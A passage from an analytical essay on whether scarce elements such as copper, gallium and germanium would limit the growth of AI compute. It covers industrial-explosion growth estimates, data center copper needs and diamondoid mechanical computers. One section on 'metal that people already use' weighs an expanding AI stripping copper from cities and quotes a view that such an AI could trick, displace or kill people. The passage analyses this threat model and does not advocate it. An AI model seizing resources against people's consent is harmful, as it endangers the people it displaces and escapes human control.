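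An elasticity of 1 or more also requires that the amount of the element in each unit of compute can shrink without limit. In the σ = 1 column, a thousandfold increase in K means that each unit contains only 1/501 of the original amount. A designer can make a film thinner or a contact smaller, but a working part needs some minimum number of atoms. Once parts reach that minimum, output stops growing unless the builder switches to a design without the element. The plentiful inputs have physical limits too, because machines are made of materials and need replacing.

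### What capable AI changes

Better software can reduce the need for every element at once. If a program does the same job with half as many operations, the job needs half as much hardware, and so half as much copper, palladium and hafnium. Unlike swapping one metal for another, this can't move the shortage to a different element.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark was falling about 13-fold a year. The rate depends heavily on the task, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates from about 3-fold a year on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold for some levels of performance.

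Models can become cheaper to run without needing less hardware. Litowitz and colleagues list six reasons for the fall in price. Better chips, less precise arithmetic, improved software and smaller models reduce the energy used for each answer, and the last three also let the same chips do more work. But Litowitz and colleagues attribute part of the fall to competition from free models, which reduces profits without saving any metal.

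Cheaper computing can also lead people to use more of it. The economist William Stanley Jevons noticed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient, because they became worth using in more places. Something similar is happening with AI. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, an index of the group's research, reported in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year and that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold annually. Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply.

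If the 13-fold fall in cost had come entirely from using less hardware, 2.6 times the capacity could have handled about 34 times as many tasks of the same kind. But people also moved to harder tasks and more capable models, which need more computing. Material use is easier to estimate. Between the A100 and the B200, operations per watt improved by about 30 percent a year. At that rate, if capacity grows 2.6-fold in a year and copper per megawatt stays the same, the copper in AI data centers still doubles.

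Jevons's effect depends on how much people want, and a company with enough computing power might stop buying more. Omohundro and Bostrom describe a kind of agent for which more compute is nearly always useful, and such an agent would have little reason to stop. Better software would let it do more with its supply of a scarce element, but it would still want more of that element.

AI can also help find substitutes. *Discovery of Sustainable Energy Materials Via the Machine‐Learned Material Space* describes a model that arranges materials by their optical properties. A researcher can start with a material that contains a rare element, such as indium, and look among its neighbors in the model for one made of more common elements. This could reduce the number of materials to test, but the model doesn't show whether a factory can make the substitute cheaply or whether it will survive years of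 use beside the other materials in a chip.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts that physical research will advance less than digital work by the end of the decade, though it also predicts strong incentives to remove the bottlenecks. Suppose finding a substitute for an element takes one year, testing it takes two, and building a plant to make it takes three, for a total of six years. If AI made the search instant, the replacement would take five years. If simulations also halved the testing time, it would take four, including three for construction.

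## Rapid automated growth with today's kinds of machines

Replacing an element is slow because it requires testing and building factories, but AI-run robots might speed up both. Several researchers expect an "industrial explosion", in which robots build mines, factories and data centers that in turn help build more robots. If data centers doubled every year and kept their present design, they would use up the world's copper reserves in about eight years. Electricity and construction time would probably slow this growth before then.

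### Robots that build robots

Davidson and Hadshar describe this scenario in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. In the first stage, AI directs people, who still do the physical work. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold, because workers would be more productive, firms would be better run, and office workers would move into manual jobs. In the second stage, robots take over the physical work, including making more robots, so output no longer depends on the number of workers. The third stage is nanotechnology.

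Davidson and Hadshar estimate that in the robot stage, the number of robots would at first double in about a year. The most recent doubling took six years. They reach this estimate in two ways. First, US manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings, so they could in principle reproduce that equipment and those buildings in about two years, and faster if AI ran the plants day and night. (The note gives both figures in billions, an obvious slip.) Second, a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year pays for itself in five months, but the robots would also have to build new factories, which raises the estimate to about a year. In one appendix, they conclude with a longer estimate of "a few years."

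Growth would then speed up, because manufacturers usually learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. Based on other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. Their upper limit is a doubling every few days or weeks, which is how fast fruit fly and rat populations can grow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the same comparison but notes that industrial growth, unlike the growth of fruit fly populations, is subject to property rights and planning approval.

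Davidson and Hadshar leave natural resources out of their growth rates. They expect energy, rather than raw materials, to limit the number of robots on Earth, and calculate that 5 percent of the sunlight reaching the planet could run 100 trillion humanoid robots at 100 watts each. That is two robots for every three square meters of land. If each contained just one kilogram of copper, the robots would need 100 billion tonnes, about 20 times as much as all known and suspected deposits contain. Copper would limit the number of robots before energy did, unless they used aluminum instead.

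### Estimates from 2026

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, has since made more detailed estimates from government data. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* uses US input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. A simplified economy with one product shows the method. Suppose each unit of output uses up a units of materials, takes d units to replace worn-out equipment, and requires k units of equipment to produce it in a year. If the economy reinvests everything left over, it grows at the rate

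g = (1 − a − d) / k

With invented values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.5, g is 0.8 a year, and the economy doubles in about ten months.

Binder (2026) solves the same problem for all the industries at once in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. With plants working as hard as they would in a national emergency, the growth rate g is 0.79. Poorer ores, a switch away from fossil fuels and construction delays lower it to 0.59, a doubling every 1.2 years. Binder calculates that if people consumed half the output, the economy would double every 20 months.

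*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* estimates doubling times of four to eight months without new technology. The robots would do without offices, build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and return to methods from as early as 1947 that used more labor and less equipment. Binder did not recalculate the effect of ore depletion for this case. Machines that wear out sooner would require more metal unless the robots recycled it.

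Binder thinks metal shortages would barely slow growth, because mining is only about 1 percent of output. Suppose copper mining accounts for 1 percent of k in the one-product economy. If poorer ore tripled the equipment needed for mining, k would rise by 2 percent and g would fall from 0.80 to 0.78. The argument holds as long as there is poorer ore to mine. At about 0.1 percent copper, miners reach Skinner's mineralogical barrier, where the energy needed per kilogram of copper jumps by a factor of 100 to 1,000. If equipment needs rose as much, g would fall to between 0.40 and 0.07. At the lower rate, the economy would take more than nine years to double.

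Binder's copper estimates stop at an economy ten times today's size, only 3.3 doublings away. By then, miners would be working ore with about 0.15 percent copper, and each tonne of copper would take roughly 3.3 times as much mining equipment as it does now. Binder proposes using aluminum instead, which could replace copper in most electrical uses, though motors and transformers wound with aluminum are about 1.3 times as large as copper ones.

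In February 2026, S&P Global reported warnings from industry analysts that shortages of battery metals and rare earth magnets could delay the mass deployment of humanoid robots. Magnets that must work at high temperatures contain dysprosium, a particularly scarce rare earth. Binder expects an automated economy to mine and process material with 50 to 100 times the mass of the dysprosium it needs, then stockpile or discard the other rare earths. This would be wasteful but would not stop growth.

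All of these growth rates assume full automation. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, thought the analysis showed an industrial explosion was possible, but that it gave very little indication of how likely one was.

### How many doublings copper allows

The world had about 100 gigawatts of data centers in 2024. At 50 tonnes of copper per megawatt, they would contain 5 million tonnes. After n doublings, the amount is

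5 million × 2ⁿ tonnes

| Doublings | Data center power | Copper in data centers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 TW | 5 million t | |
| 3 | 0.8 TW | 40 million t | Less than two years of mine output |
| 5 | 3.2 TW | 160 million t | Power close to the world's present electricity use |
| 8 | 26 TW | 1.3 billion t | More than all copper reserves |
| 10 | 102 TW | 5.1 billion t | More than all known and suspected deposits |
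| 21 | 210,000 TW | 10 trillion t | Power greater than all the sunlight reaching Earth |
| 27 | 13 million TW | 670 trillion t | More than all the copper in the continental crust |

These starting figures are reasonable. Fifty tonnes of copper per megawatt is above S&P Global's figure of 39 for AI training, but data center capacity had grown to about 150 gigawatts by 2025, which at 39 tonnes per megawatt would require about 6 million tonnes. The U.S. Geological Survey puts copper reserves at 980 million tonnes. It estimates that identified deposits held 1.5 billion tonnes of unmined copper in 2015 and that undiscovered deposits hold another 3.5 billion. The continental crust weighs about 21 billion billion tonnes and is 27 parts per million copper, so it contains about 570 trillion tonnes of the metal.

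These dates are not very sensitive to errors in the figures. Using 27 or 66 tonnes per megawatt, the ends of the published range, shifts each date by less than one doubling time. If the deposits held twice as much copper as the Survey estimates, they would last one doubling time longer.

The last row is only a theoretical limit. A builder with present methods would have to stop using copper long before it had mined the whole crust, because of the mineralogical barrier.

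Mines would fall behind much earlier. The third doubling adds 20 million tonnes of copper in a year, nearly as much as all the world's mines now produce, and the eighth adds 640 million, about 28 times current mine production. By comparison, S&P Global expects copper demand to grow by just over half a doubling by 2040.

Redesigning data centers to use a tenth as much copper would allow log₂(10), or about 3.3, extra doublings. Their copper needs would exceed the reserves after 10.9 doublings instead of 7.6, and all known and suspected deposits after 13.3 instead of 10. At one doubling a year, this delays the limit by a little over three years. If growth sped up as Davidson and Hadshar expect, with the growth rate doubling after every three doublings, the first ten doublings would take about five and a half years. The new design would then delay the limit by only about four months. A design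 with no copper would remove the copper limit.

Gallium and germanium would run short soon after copper. At the IEA's upper estimate of 4.5 kg of gallium per megawatt, the starting 100 gigawatts needs 450 tonnes, and the million tonnes in the world's bauxite resources would last for about 11 doublings. Optical fiber might need at most 28.5 tonnes of germanium per 100 gigawatts, so the 119,000 tonnes that OFREMI calls easily recoverable would last for about 12 doublings. Despite their very different abundances, all three elements would run short within about two doublings of one another, so eliminating the use of copper would gain only about one doubling before gallium became the limit. But the IEA's gallium figure is probably far too high, and silicon can replace gallium in power supplies.

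The calculation is also too generous because it assumes that all the copper goes to data centers. People have mined about 800 million tonnes so far. If the whole economy kept doubling without changing how it uses copper, it would need another 800 million tonnes for the first doubling, 1.6 billion for the second and 3.2 billion for the third. The total of 5.6 billion tonnes is more than the Survey's estimate for all remaining deposits, so an automated economy would have to switch much of its wiring to aluminum within its first few doublings.

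### Power, factories and construction time

Electricity now limits the growth of data centers. According to *AI for AI* (2026), US data centers used 76 terawatt-hours in 2018 and more than 200 in 2025, a rate that doubles use about every five years. Their share of US electricity rose from 1.9 to 4.8 percent.

*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber et al., 2026) reports waits of more than five years for a grid connection in some regions and four to seven years for a new gas turbine. Other electrical equipment often has backlogs of several years. *AI's Hidden Mineral Crisis* (Amoah, Brown et al., 2026) also finds that the main constraints are power infrastructure, electrical equipment and mineral processing.

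Data center companies will pay a lot to avoid these waits. Newkirk and colleagues compared grid connections with on-site gas and with solar panels and batteries. When they included the value of computing lost during construction, solar and batteries with direct-current wiring were the cheapest option in 85 percent of US locations, or 55 percent if gas plants could be built faster. These solar systems take about two years to permit and build. They use more copper because a data center that runs all night needs several megawatts of panels for each megawatt it draws.

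Even with robots, electricity would still limit growth at first. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* models how the US economy would change from its current form to the one that grows fastest. Machinery production doubles within months, but energy production takes about four years to double because it is already large and needs a lot of equipment. It then doubles again in about two years. If data centers doubled every year, their share of US electricity would rise from 4.8 percent to 38 percent after four years and 77 percent after six. In the seventh year they would need practically all of it, shortly before they needed more copper than the world's reserves contain.

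Construction delays slow everything else. Part 3 gives a simple model in which equipment starts work only τ years after the builder pays for it. If growth without any delay would be g₀, the actual rate is the g that solves

g = g₀ × e^(−gτ)

The next table uses a g₀ of 0.8 a year. Its last column shows 2^τ − 1, the number of projects that must be under way for each one already running for capacity to double every year.

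| Project | Lead time | Doubling time if everything took this long | Under way for each one running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's Shanghai car factory | 168 days | 1.1 years | 0.4 |
| Solar and batteries for a data center | 2 years | 1.8 years | 3 |
| Advanced chip factory | about 3 years | 2.2 years | 7 |
| Gas turbine, including the waiting list | 4–7 years | 2.6–3.5 years | 15–127 |
| Copper mine, from discovery | 17 years | 6.1 years | about 131,000 |

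Nobody could develop 131,000 copper mines for each one operating. But physical construction accounts for only 2.3 of the 17 years it takes to develop a mine, and if development took only that long, the number would fall to about four for each one operating. AI could shorten much of the remaining time only if governments and landowners let it. Binder leaves waiting lists for equipment such as turbines out of the model, because a shortage of factories causes them, not the time it takes to make a turbine. Leaving them out is reasonable for an economy that has already built the factories, but not for the first few years.

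Chip production could be harder to expand than power. Akimitsu finds that one company does almost 90 percent of the advanced packaging that AI accelerators need, one makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and three supply nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. A commenter on Part 1 expected advanced chip production to be the main obstacle to yearly doubling. Binder disagreed, arguing that chips are a small share of the equipment a growing economy needs and that a builder could compensate for long lead times by starting more factories. Another commenter suggested using older chips, which are easier to make in large numbers. That would ease the shortage of printing machines but require more power and copper for the same compute.

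Heat becomes a limit later. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman says the hardest physical limit to get around is Earth's ability to release waste heat. After 17 doublings, the data centers in the copper calculation would give off 13,000 terawatts of heat, about 7 percent of the power Earth receives from the sun. They would reach that point seven doublings after using up the copper deposits and ten doublings before using up the copper in the crust.

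Nachtrieb and Smith argue in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) that AI could raise annual growth in electricity use from 3 to 15 percent. At 15 percent, it would take about 65 years for the world's total energy use to equal all the sunlight reaching Earth.

### Metal that people already use

An AI short of copper could take it from buildings and power grids. The copper industry usually estimates that about two thirds of all the copper ever mined is still in use. That is 530 million tonnes, or roughly 65 kg per person. Binder assumes that nearly all of the copper ever mined is still in use. The U.S. Geological Survey counts metal in use and in waste sites among the sources of future supply.

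Some of this copper is far more concentrated than in ore, which now averages around 0.5 percent copper. Ordinary building cable is more than half copper by weight, and a car is between 1 and 2 percent. A house has a lower concentration than ore, at perhaps 0.1 or 0.2 percent, and so do many landfills. But the copper in a house is already refined metal in wires and pipes, so a robot could pull it out without crushing the building or smelting anything.

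A fast-growing AI would get little from recycling its own machines. If its stock doubles every year, equipment that is at least five years old makes up only 1/32 of the total, so scrapping all of it would supply about 3 percent of the next doubling. The copper that people use would help much more at first. It would be enough for almost seven doublings of the data centers without any new mines, and it would be available while mines were still being built. Scarcity could therefore give an expanding AI a stronger reason to dismantle a city than a general wish for more matter would.

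In Part 2's model, scrapping existing buildings and machines speeds up growth by a few months at most. The gain is small because much of the surplus is housing, which is of little use for making factories, and because the model keeps people's consumption at today's level, so the planner can't scrap what they need. An AI that did not care about people could scrap those things too, so it could gain more than the planner does in the model.

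Mining poorer ore may still cost less than a conflict. Tripling the price of copper would add only about 8 percent to the cost of an AI data center. Seabed nodules in one part of the Pacific hold another 230 million tonnes of copper, although nobody yet mines them commercially. Using aluminum instead would make much of this copper unnecessary.

The AI could also trade for the copper in use, all of which would cost about $6 trillion at $11,500 a tonne, around 5 percent of the world's yearly economic output. Owners would want much more for wires they depend on, but the AI could offer to replace the wires with aluminum ones. About 260 million tonnes of aluminum would carry the same current as all 530 million tonnes of copper, and the world already makes that much aluminum in under four years. An economy that doubled every year could soon afford both the aluminum and a generous payment. A war,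 by contrast, might destroy power plants and chip factories worth far more to the AI than the copper.

People would get such an offer only if the AI valued their consent or feared their resistance. A commenter on Part 1 compares people to unimportant "native critters" on a planet where someone is building automated factories. The builder could pay them for a resource, trick them, push them out or kill them, and the economy would grow in every case. Taking the copper would be most dangerous for an AI in the early years, when it still relied on people's mines and power plants, but the copper would also be most useful then. After ten yearly doublings, the AI might have little to fear, but all the copper in use would supply less than two months of growth.

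## Computers built mostly from carbon

A builder who ran out of copper could, in principle, compute without wires. Engineers have designed computers in which tiny solid parts push and block one another. Nearly all the atoms in those parts are carbon or hydrogen, and the main material is diamondoid, a stiff, diamond-like form of carbon that usually has hydrogen on its surface. Such a computer would need no copper, gallium or palladium, but its builder could run short of carbon. Nobody has built one at the scale of molecules. The designs assume mature nanotechnology, particularly mechanosynthesis, which makes chemical bonds by bringing molecules together mechanically at a chosen place.

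### Logic with sliding rods

The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed "rod logic" and described the design in full in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, which built on his 1991 MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation*.

Rods about 1 nanometer wide slide through channels in a solid block. An output rod crosses several input rods at right angles, and the rods have knobs where they cross. An input rod represents 1 if it has slid forward and 0 if it has stayed put. If any input is 1, its knob blocks the output rod. A clock mechanism then pulls on the output rod, which moves only if nothing blocks it. The output is therefore 1 when every input is 0, and 0 otherwise. This is a NOR gate, and enough NOR gates can perform any logical function.

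In *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, Freitas (1999) summarizes Drexler's example processor, which has a million rod crossings and 10,000 registers (memory cells), fits in a cube 400 nanometers wide, and weighs about 10⁻¹⁶ kg. It performs about a billion operations per second on 60 billionths of a watt. About 312,000 of these processors would match the 312 trillion operations per second of an A100. Together they would weigh 30 billionths of a gram and draw 0.02 watts, compared with the A100's 400 watts. The comparison is rough because the two processors perform different kinds of operations.

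Erasing data probably takes more of that power than the logic does. Each crossing loses about 1.3 × 10⁻²³ joules per cycle, or 13 billionths of a watt for a million crossings at a billion cycles per second. Erasing a bit costs at least

kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so 10,000 registers that each erase one bit per cycle would lose at least 29 billionths of a watt.

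### Links and rotary joints

Drexler's design uses springs and rods that slide in channels, and the sliding causes friction. *Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints* (Merkle, Freitas and colleagues, 2018) replaces these parts with stiff bars and pivots.

Their basic part is a parallelogram of bars that stands upright for 0 and leans to one side for 1. A "lock" is two such parallelograms joined by a bar. Each parallelogram can move only if the connecting bar stays parallel to its side bars. When one leans, it tilts the connecting bar and the other jams, so at most one can be 1 at a time.

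The second part, a "balance," is a bar with a pivot at each end and one in the middle. When the clock pushes on the middle, the locks determine which end moves by holding the other end still.

Each bit has two links, one that moves for 0 and one that moves for 1. To compute "A and B," the clock pushes a balance, and A's locks determine which way the push goes. If A is 1, the push goes on to a second balance, where B's locks direct it in the same way. The push reaches the output's 1 link only if both A and B are 1. Otherwise, it reaches the output's 0 link. Chains of these parts with a four-step clock can also store data, so the system can compute anything an ordinary computer can, given enough time and memory.

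The molecular version of one lock has 87,595 carbon atoms and 33,100 hydrogen atoms, so it is 97 percent carbon by mass. It measures about 27 by 32 by 7 nanometers, almost 400 times the volume of a crossing in rod logic. Each pivot is a single chemical bond that a part can turn around.

### How much energy a lock would use

*Evaluating the Friction of Rotary Joints in Molecular Machines* (2017) simulates a small diamond rotor that hangs between two of these pivots at room temperature. From its results, Merkle and colleagues calculate that a joint loses 2.4 × 10⁻²⁷ joules per movement at 100 million movements per second, and a whole lock about ten times as much. The lock's loss is around 100,000 times less than the energy needed to erase a bit, so the computer would benefit fully from the low friction only if it hardly ever erased anything. The design allows for this because it is reversible,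 which means that if the clock runs backward, the data flow back from the outputs to the inputs.

*Back to the Future* (2018), an article on reversible computing, reports an estimate of 1.28 × 10²¹ operations per second per watt for this design, more than a billion times the A100's 7.8 × 10¹¹.

Friction in the joints may be the smallest of the losses, however. Merkle and colleagues give an example in which half the lock's mass swings back and forth with a top speed of 6.28 meters per second. The kinetic energy is

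½ × 9 × 10⁻²² × 6.28² = 1.8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules

or about 740,000 times the friction. The clock has to take this energy back at the end of each movement and reuse it. If it recovered 99 percent, the remaining 1 percent would still be over 7,000 times the friction loss. *Simulation of reversible molecular mechanical logic gates and circuits* (2022) warns that mechanical gates will probably recover energy less well than the purpose-built vibrating beams that set the records, because the gates are neither perfectly rigid nor perfectly elastic. Merkle and colleagues acknowledge that their design must avoid other losses, but they leave the details of the clock out of their paper.

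Even with a 1 percent loss, a lock would use 1.8 × 10⁻²² joules per movement. An A100's power, divided among its 54 billion transistors, is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per transistor per clock cycle. The billionfold advantage looks doubtful, but an advantage of several thousandfold would remain even with a fairly poor clock. Running more slowly would also help, because kinetic energy falls with the square of the speed.

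Another objection is that heat makes small parts shake. Merkle and colleagues calculate that a joint has a sideways stiffness of 13 newtons per meter, which lets it wobble by about 0.02 nanometers at room temperature. The lock's parts move by around 10 nanometers, but long links bend more than joints do, so the real margin is smaller than these figures suggest. A designer can always make the parts bigger and slower until the shaking no longer matters, but each step gives up some of the advantage over transistors.

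Mechanical computers would also respond slowly. Freitas notes that a push travels through diamond at the speed of sound, about 10,000 meters per second, and estimates the fastest switching time at around 50 trillionths of a second. Electronic devices might eventually switch at least a thousand times faster. For now, heat limits most chips to a few billion cycles per second, not much faster than Drexler's processor.

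### The elements in the machine

Merkle and colleagues' lock is unusual in needing only two elements. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) lists the composition of three earlier diamondoid machine parts, which together use eight elements. One part, a gear, is 53 percent silicon, 20 percent carbon and almost 8 percent sulfur by mass.

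Suppose a builder makes these gears from living tissue and gets the silicon from rock. A hundred kilograms of human tissue has enough carbon for 115 kg of gears but enough sulfur for only 2.6 kg, so sulfur sets the limit in the formula N = min(M_i / a_i). Freitas expects careful design to reduce the need for several of the scarcer elements, and the all-carbon lock shows that a designer can leave out sulfur entirely.

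Carbon can also form transistors. A carbon nanotube is a one-atom-thick sheet of carbon rolled into a tube about a nanometer wide, and some nanotubes are semiconductors. A nanotube transistor works like a silicon one, with the tube as its channel, but it still needs metal contacts to get current in and out. Researchers have often used palladium contacts for transistors that carry positive charge, because palladium bonds well to the tube and lets that charge in easily. Scandium does the same for negative charge. In 2019 a team at MIT made a working processor from more than 14,000 nanotube transistors, using platinum and titanium for the contacts and hafnium oxide in half of the transistors.

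The contacts would need very little palladium. A chip with 27 billion palladium-contact transistors, each with two contacts measuring 20 by 100 by 20 nanometers, would contain 26 micrograms. About 50 kg of average rock holds that much, whereas it would take 400 tonnes to supply the palladium in one A100. Scandium is even less of a problem, since it is thousands of times as abundant as palladium in the crust. Nanotube chips would therefore ease the palladium shortage despite containing some, as long as the builder also removed palladium from the circuit board.

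### Germanium as a tool

A computer made only of carbon and hydrogen may still require a rarer element, such as germanium, to build. In *A Minimal Toolset for Positional Diamond Mechanosynthesis* (2008), Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle worked out a set of nine molecular tools for building diamond. Each is a small molecule on a handle that a machine can position. One type removes a hydrogen atom from a surface, another adds one, and a third sets down a pair of carbon atoms. The tools contain germanium as well as carbon and hydrogen.

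The tool that places carbon has to hold it firmly on the way to the surface and then release it. Carbon usually bonds less strongly to germanium than to other carbon, so when the tool pulls back, the bond between the carbon and the tool's germanium atom should break first, leaving the germanium on the tool.

Freitas and Merkle calculated that the tools could make more of themselves from four simple gases, and that a builder could recharge each tool after use. They examined 328 reaction steps and 354 side reactions. Their computer calculations suggest high reliability at 80 kelvin (−193°C) and moderate reliability at room temperature.

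Recharging the tools greatly reduces the amount of germanium needed. A germanium atom weighs three times as much as the two carbon atoms it places, so if every pair needed a fresh germanium atom, a tonne of carbon parts would use 3 tonnes of germanium. The world's annual germanium use would then be enough for only about 114 tonnes of parts. If each tool lasted for a million placements, a tonne of parts would need 3 grams.

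Average rock contains 320 parts per million of carbon, by Freitas's figure, and about 1.4 of germanium. To use all the carbon, a builder would have to use each germanium atom in its tools about 700 times. With fewer uses, the supply of germanium would limit production, even though the computers contain none. Helium limits chip factories in the same way, except that helium escapes into the air, while a germanium tool stays in the machine.

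### Placing carbon atoms in 2026

Researchers have moved single atoms with microscopes since 1990. diyhpl.us' *molecular manufacturing* dates the first mechanosynthesis to 2003, when Oyabu and colleagues pulled an atom out of a silicon surface and put it back. Building something by repeating such steps is harder. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) reports placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on silicon and adding further pairs on top. The team, which includes Freitas and Merkle, works at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa.

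An ordinary scanning tunneling microscope moves a sharp tip over a flat surface and measures a tiny current between them. Cowie and colleagues instead scattered tall molecules on a flat silicon surface and brought the flat end of a second piece of silicon close above them. One of the molecules then serves as both the microscope's tip and the tool that delivers the carbon. Each molecule has three legs, a germanium atom, a pair of carbon atoms on top of that, and an iodine atom as a cap. The team worked at 4 kelvin (−269°C).

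To place a pair of carbon atoms, the researchers first remove two hydrogen atoms from the upper silicon with voltage pulses, which leaves two reactive spots. They then knock the iodine off a molecule, line it up with those spots and switch off the voltage, so that only mechanical force drives the reaction. They repeatedly bring the two surfaces together and pull them apart, going 0.05 nanometers closer each time and taking an image after each try. When the carbon touches the silicon, it bonds. As the surfaces separate, the bond to the germanium breaks, and the pair settles across the two spots.

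| Step | Successes | Attempts | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| First carbon pair | 184 | 197 | 93% |
| Second pair beside it | 71 | 73 | 97% |
| Third pair, on top of one | 45 | 49 | 92% |
| Fourth pair, on top of the other | 27 | 32 | 84% |

If the yields are independent, all four steps would succeed in about 70 percent of runs, each producing a pattern of eight carbon atoms. The largest pattern so far is an X of nine pairs, or 18 atoms. Cowie and colleagues identify these structures by comparing images with simulations and ruling out alternatives. They couldn't analyze the few atoms chemically, but the evidence is strong because the same changes in the image appeared each time.

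The result answers part of an objection that the chemist Richard Smalley raised in 2001. He argued that a machine's "fingers" would be too fat to control all the atoms in a reaction and too sticky to release the one they carried. Drexler replied that enzymes guide reactions without fingers. In 351 attempts, Cowie and colleagues' tool usually released the carbon at the right place, so stickiness does not prevent this particular reaction at 4 kelvin. The tool took a hydrogen atom from the surface by mistake nine times and pulled out a silicon atom perhaps once.

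Cowie and colleagues' simulations of the transfer predicted this result, but a separate estimate put the carbon's bond to germanium about 1 percent stronger than its bond to silicon, so the carbon might have stayed on the tool. In the experiment, the germanium bond was nearly always the one that broke. Freitas and Merkle's toolset is also based on calculated energies, so some of its 328 steps could turn out differently in the laboratory, especially where two bonds are almost equally strong.

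### From eighteen atoms to a lock

One lock would take about 43,800 placements of carbon pairs, not counting the hydrogen. For an even chance of getting them all right without repairs, the error rate would have to fall from about 7 percent to 0.0016 percent, more than 4,000 times lower. At one placement an hour, the work would take five years. Drexler's proposed manipulators, which nobody has built, would make a million placements a second and finish in a twentieth of a second.

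Cowie and colleagues also used a new molecule for every pair, so they have not yet shown that a tool can be recharged. Their carbon forms short chains on silicon, but a lock needs solid diamond-like bars and moving joints. When the 2017 friction study was published, nobody could synthesize its rotor. *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* (2021) says the necessary fabrication technology may not exist for decades. AI could speed up the design of tools and reactions, but building a lock also requires far faster and more reliable machines to carry out those reactions.

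### Where the carbon is

A builder with those machines would still need carbon. The next table combines Freitas's inventory with more recent estimates. A gigatonne is a billion tonnes.

| Location | Carbon (gigatonnes) | Compared with all human bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Human bodies | 0.1 | 1 |
| All living things | about 550 | 5,500 times |
| Air | about 900 | 9,000 times |
| Soil | roughly 2,000 | 20,000 times |
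| Coal | 10,000–20,000 | 100,000–200,000 times |
| Dissolved in the ocean | 38,000 | 380,000 times |
| Rock | 10 million or more | over 100 million times |

Freitas gives 520 gigatonnes for the carbon in the air, but the correct figure for 2000 was about 770, and it has risen since. Freitas seems to have treated parts per million by volume as parts per million by mass, which gives too low a total because carbon dioxide is about 1.5 times as heavy as air. Freitas's estimate for living things, 1,100 gigatonnes, is twice the usual one today. The figure for rock is the least certain, and some geochemists put it at over 70 million gigatonnes.

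Most of the carbon in rock is in limestone and similar minerals. Pure limestone is 12 percent carbon, almost 400 times the average for the crust. Freeing carbon dioxide from limestone takes about 15 megajoules per kilogram of carbon, and splitting off the oxygen takes another 33. Skinner's estimate of the energy needed to extract copper from ordinary rock was over a thousand times higher. Someone building computers from carbon would face no mineralogical barrier until the limestone ran out.

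### Whether carbon or power runs out first

At full speed, carbon computers would use so much power that the builder would run short of energy long before carbon. A kilogram of Drexler's processors would draw 600 megawatts. All the sunlight reaching Earth, about 175,000 terawatts, could run only 290,000 tonnes of them, and the world's coal mines produce that much carbon in under an hour. Collecting the sunlight would take more carbon than building the computers. A carbon film one micrometer thick over the whole planet would weigh nearly 2 gigatonnes, which is still a small share of the carbon in the air.

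Carbon becomes more important as machines become more efficient, because the same power can run more of them. The figures for locks are based on 100 million movements per second.

| Design | Power per kilogram | Mass that all the sunlight could run |
|---|---|---|
| Rod logic | 600 MW | 290,000 tonnes |
| Locks that lose 1% of their kinetic energy | 10 MW | 18 million tonnes |
| Locks that lose energy only to joint friction | 1.3 kW | 130 billion tonnes |

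In the last case, the computers would need about a seventh of the carbon in the air. The builder would have a reason to take still more. Friction per movement is proportional to speed, so the power each lock uses is cf², where f is the number of movements per second and c is a constant. With n locks and a fixed total power P,

P = ncf²

and the total number of movements per second is

nf = √(nP / c)

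Four times as many locks, each running at half the speed, would double the computing done with the same power. Carbon and power have an elasticity of substitution of 1, so more carbon always helps, but each addition helps less. Using all the carbon in the air and ocean instead of 130 gigatonnes, a 300-fold increase, would raise computing about 17-fold. In practice, the gains would end sooner because of data erasure and other energy losses that don't shrink as the locks slow down.

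### Building from the rest of the rock

Carbon is very scarce in the Earth's crust. A tonne of average crustal rock contains 320 grams of it, enough for 330 grams of locks. That is still about 80 times the mass of A100s that the same tonne would yield. But the rock also contains 466 kg of oxygen, 277 kg of silicon and 81 kg of aluminum, which would go unused in carbon computers. The premise that any matter can be turned into computers is therefore false for this design, even with perfect control over atoms.

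Those elements might be useful in other stiff materials. *Nanofactory*, a website on molecular manufacturing, lists twelve elements for diamondoid machinery, including silicon, oxygen and aluminum.

| Material | Carbon by mass | Stiffness (diamond = 1) | Yield from a tonne of average rock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 100% | 1 | 0.32 kg |
| Silicon carbide | 30% | about 0.4 | 1.1 kg |
| Sapphire (alumina) | 0 | about 0.4 | 154 kg |
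| Silica | 0 | about 0.07 | 593 kg |

Silicon carbide has the most similar chemistry to diamond, since each of its atoms also bonds firmly to four others. But half its atoms are carbon, so a given supply of carbon makes only 3.3 times as much silicon carbide as diamond by mass.

Sapphire contains no carbon and is almost as stiff as the rods Drexler assumed, which were about half as stiff as diamond. Freitas says it is often proposed because it is strong and can't burn. But sapphire is an oxide, and oxide surfaces attract water and tend to stick to one another, whereas hydrogen-covered diamond is smooth and unreactive. Freitas and Merkle's tools don't build oxides, so someone would have to design new tools to make sapphire parts.

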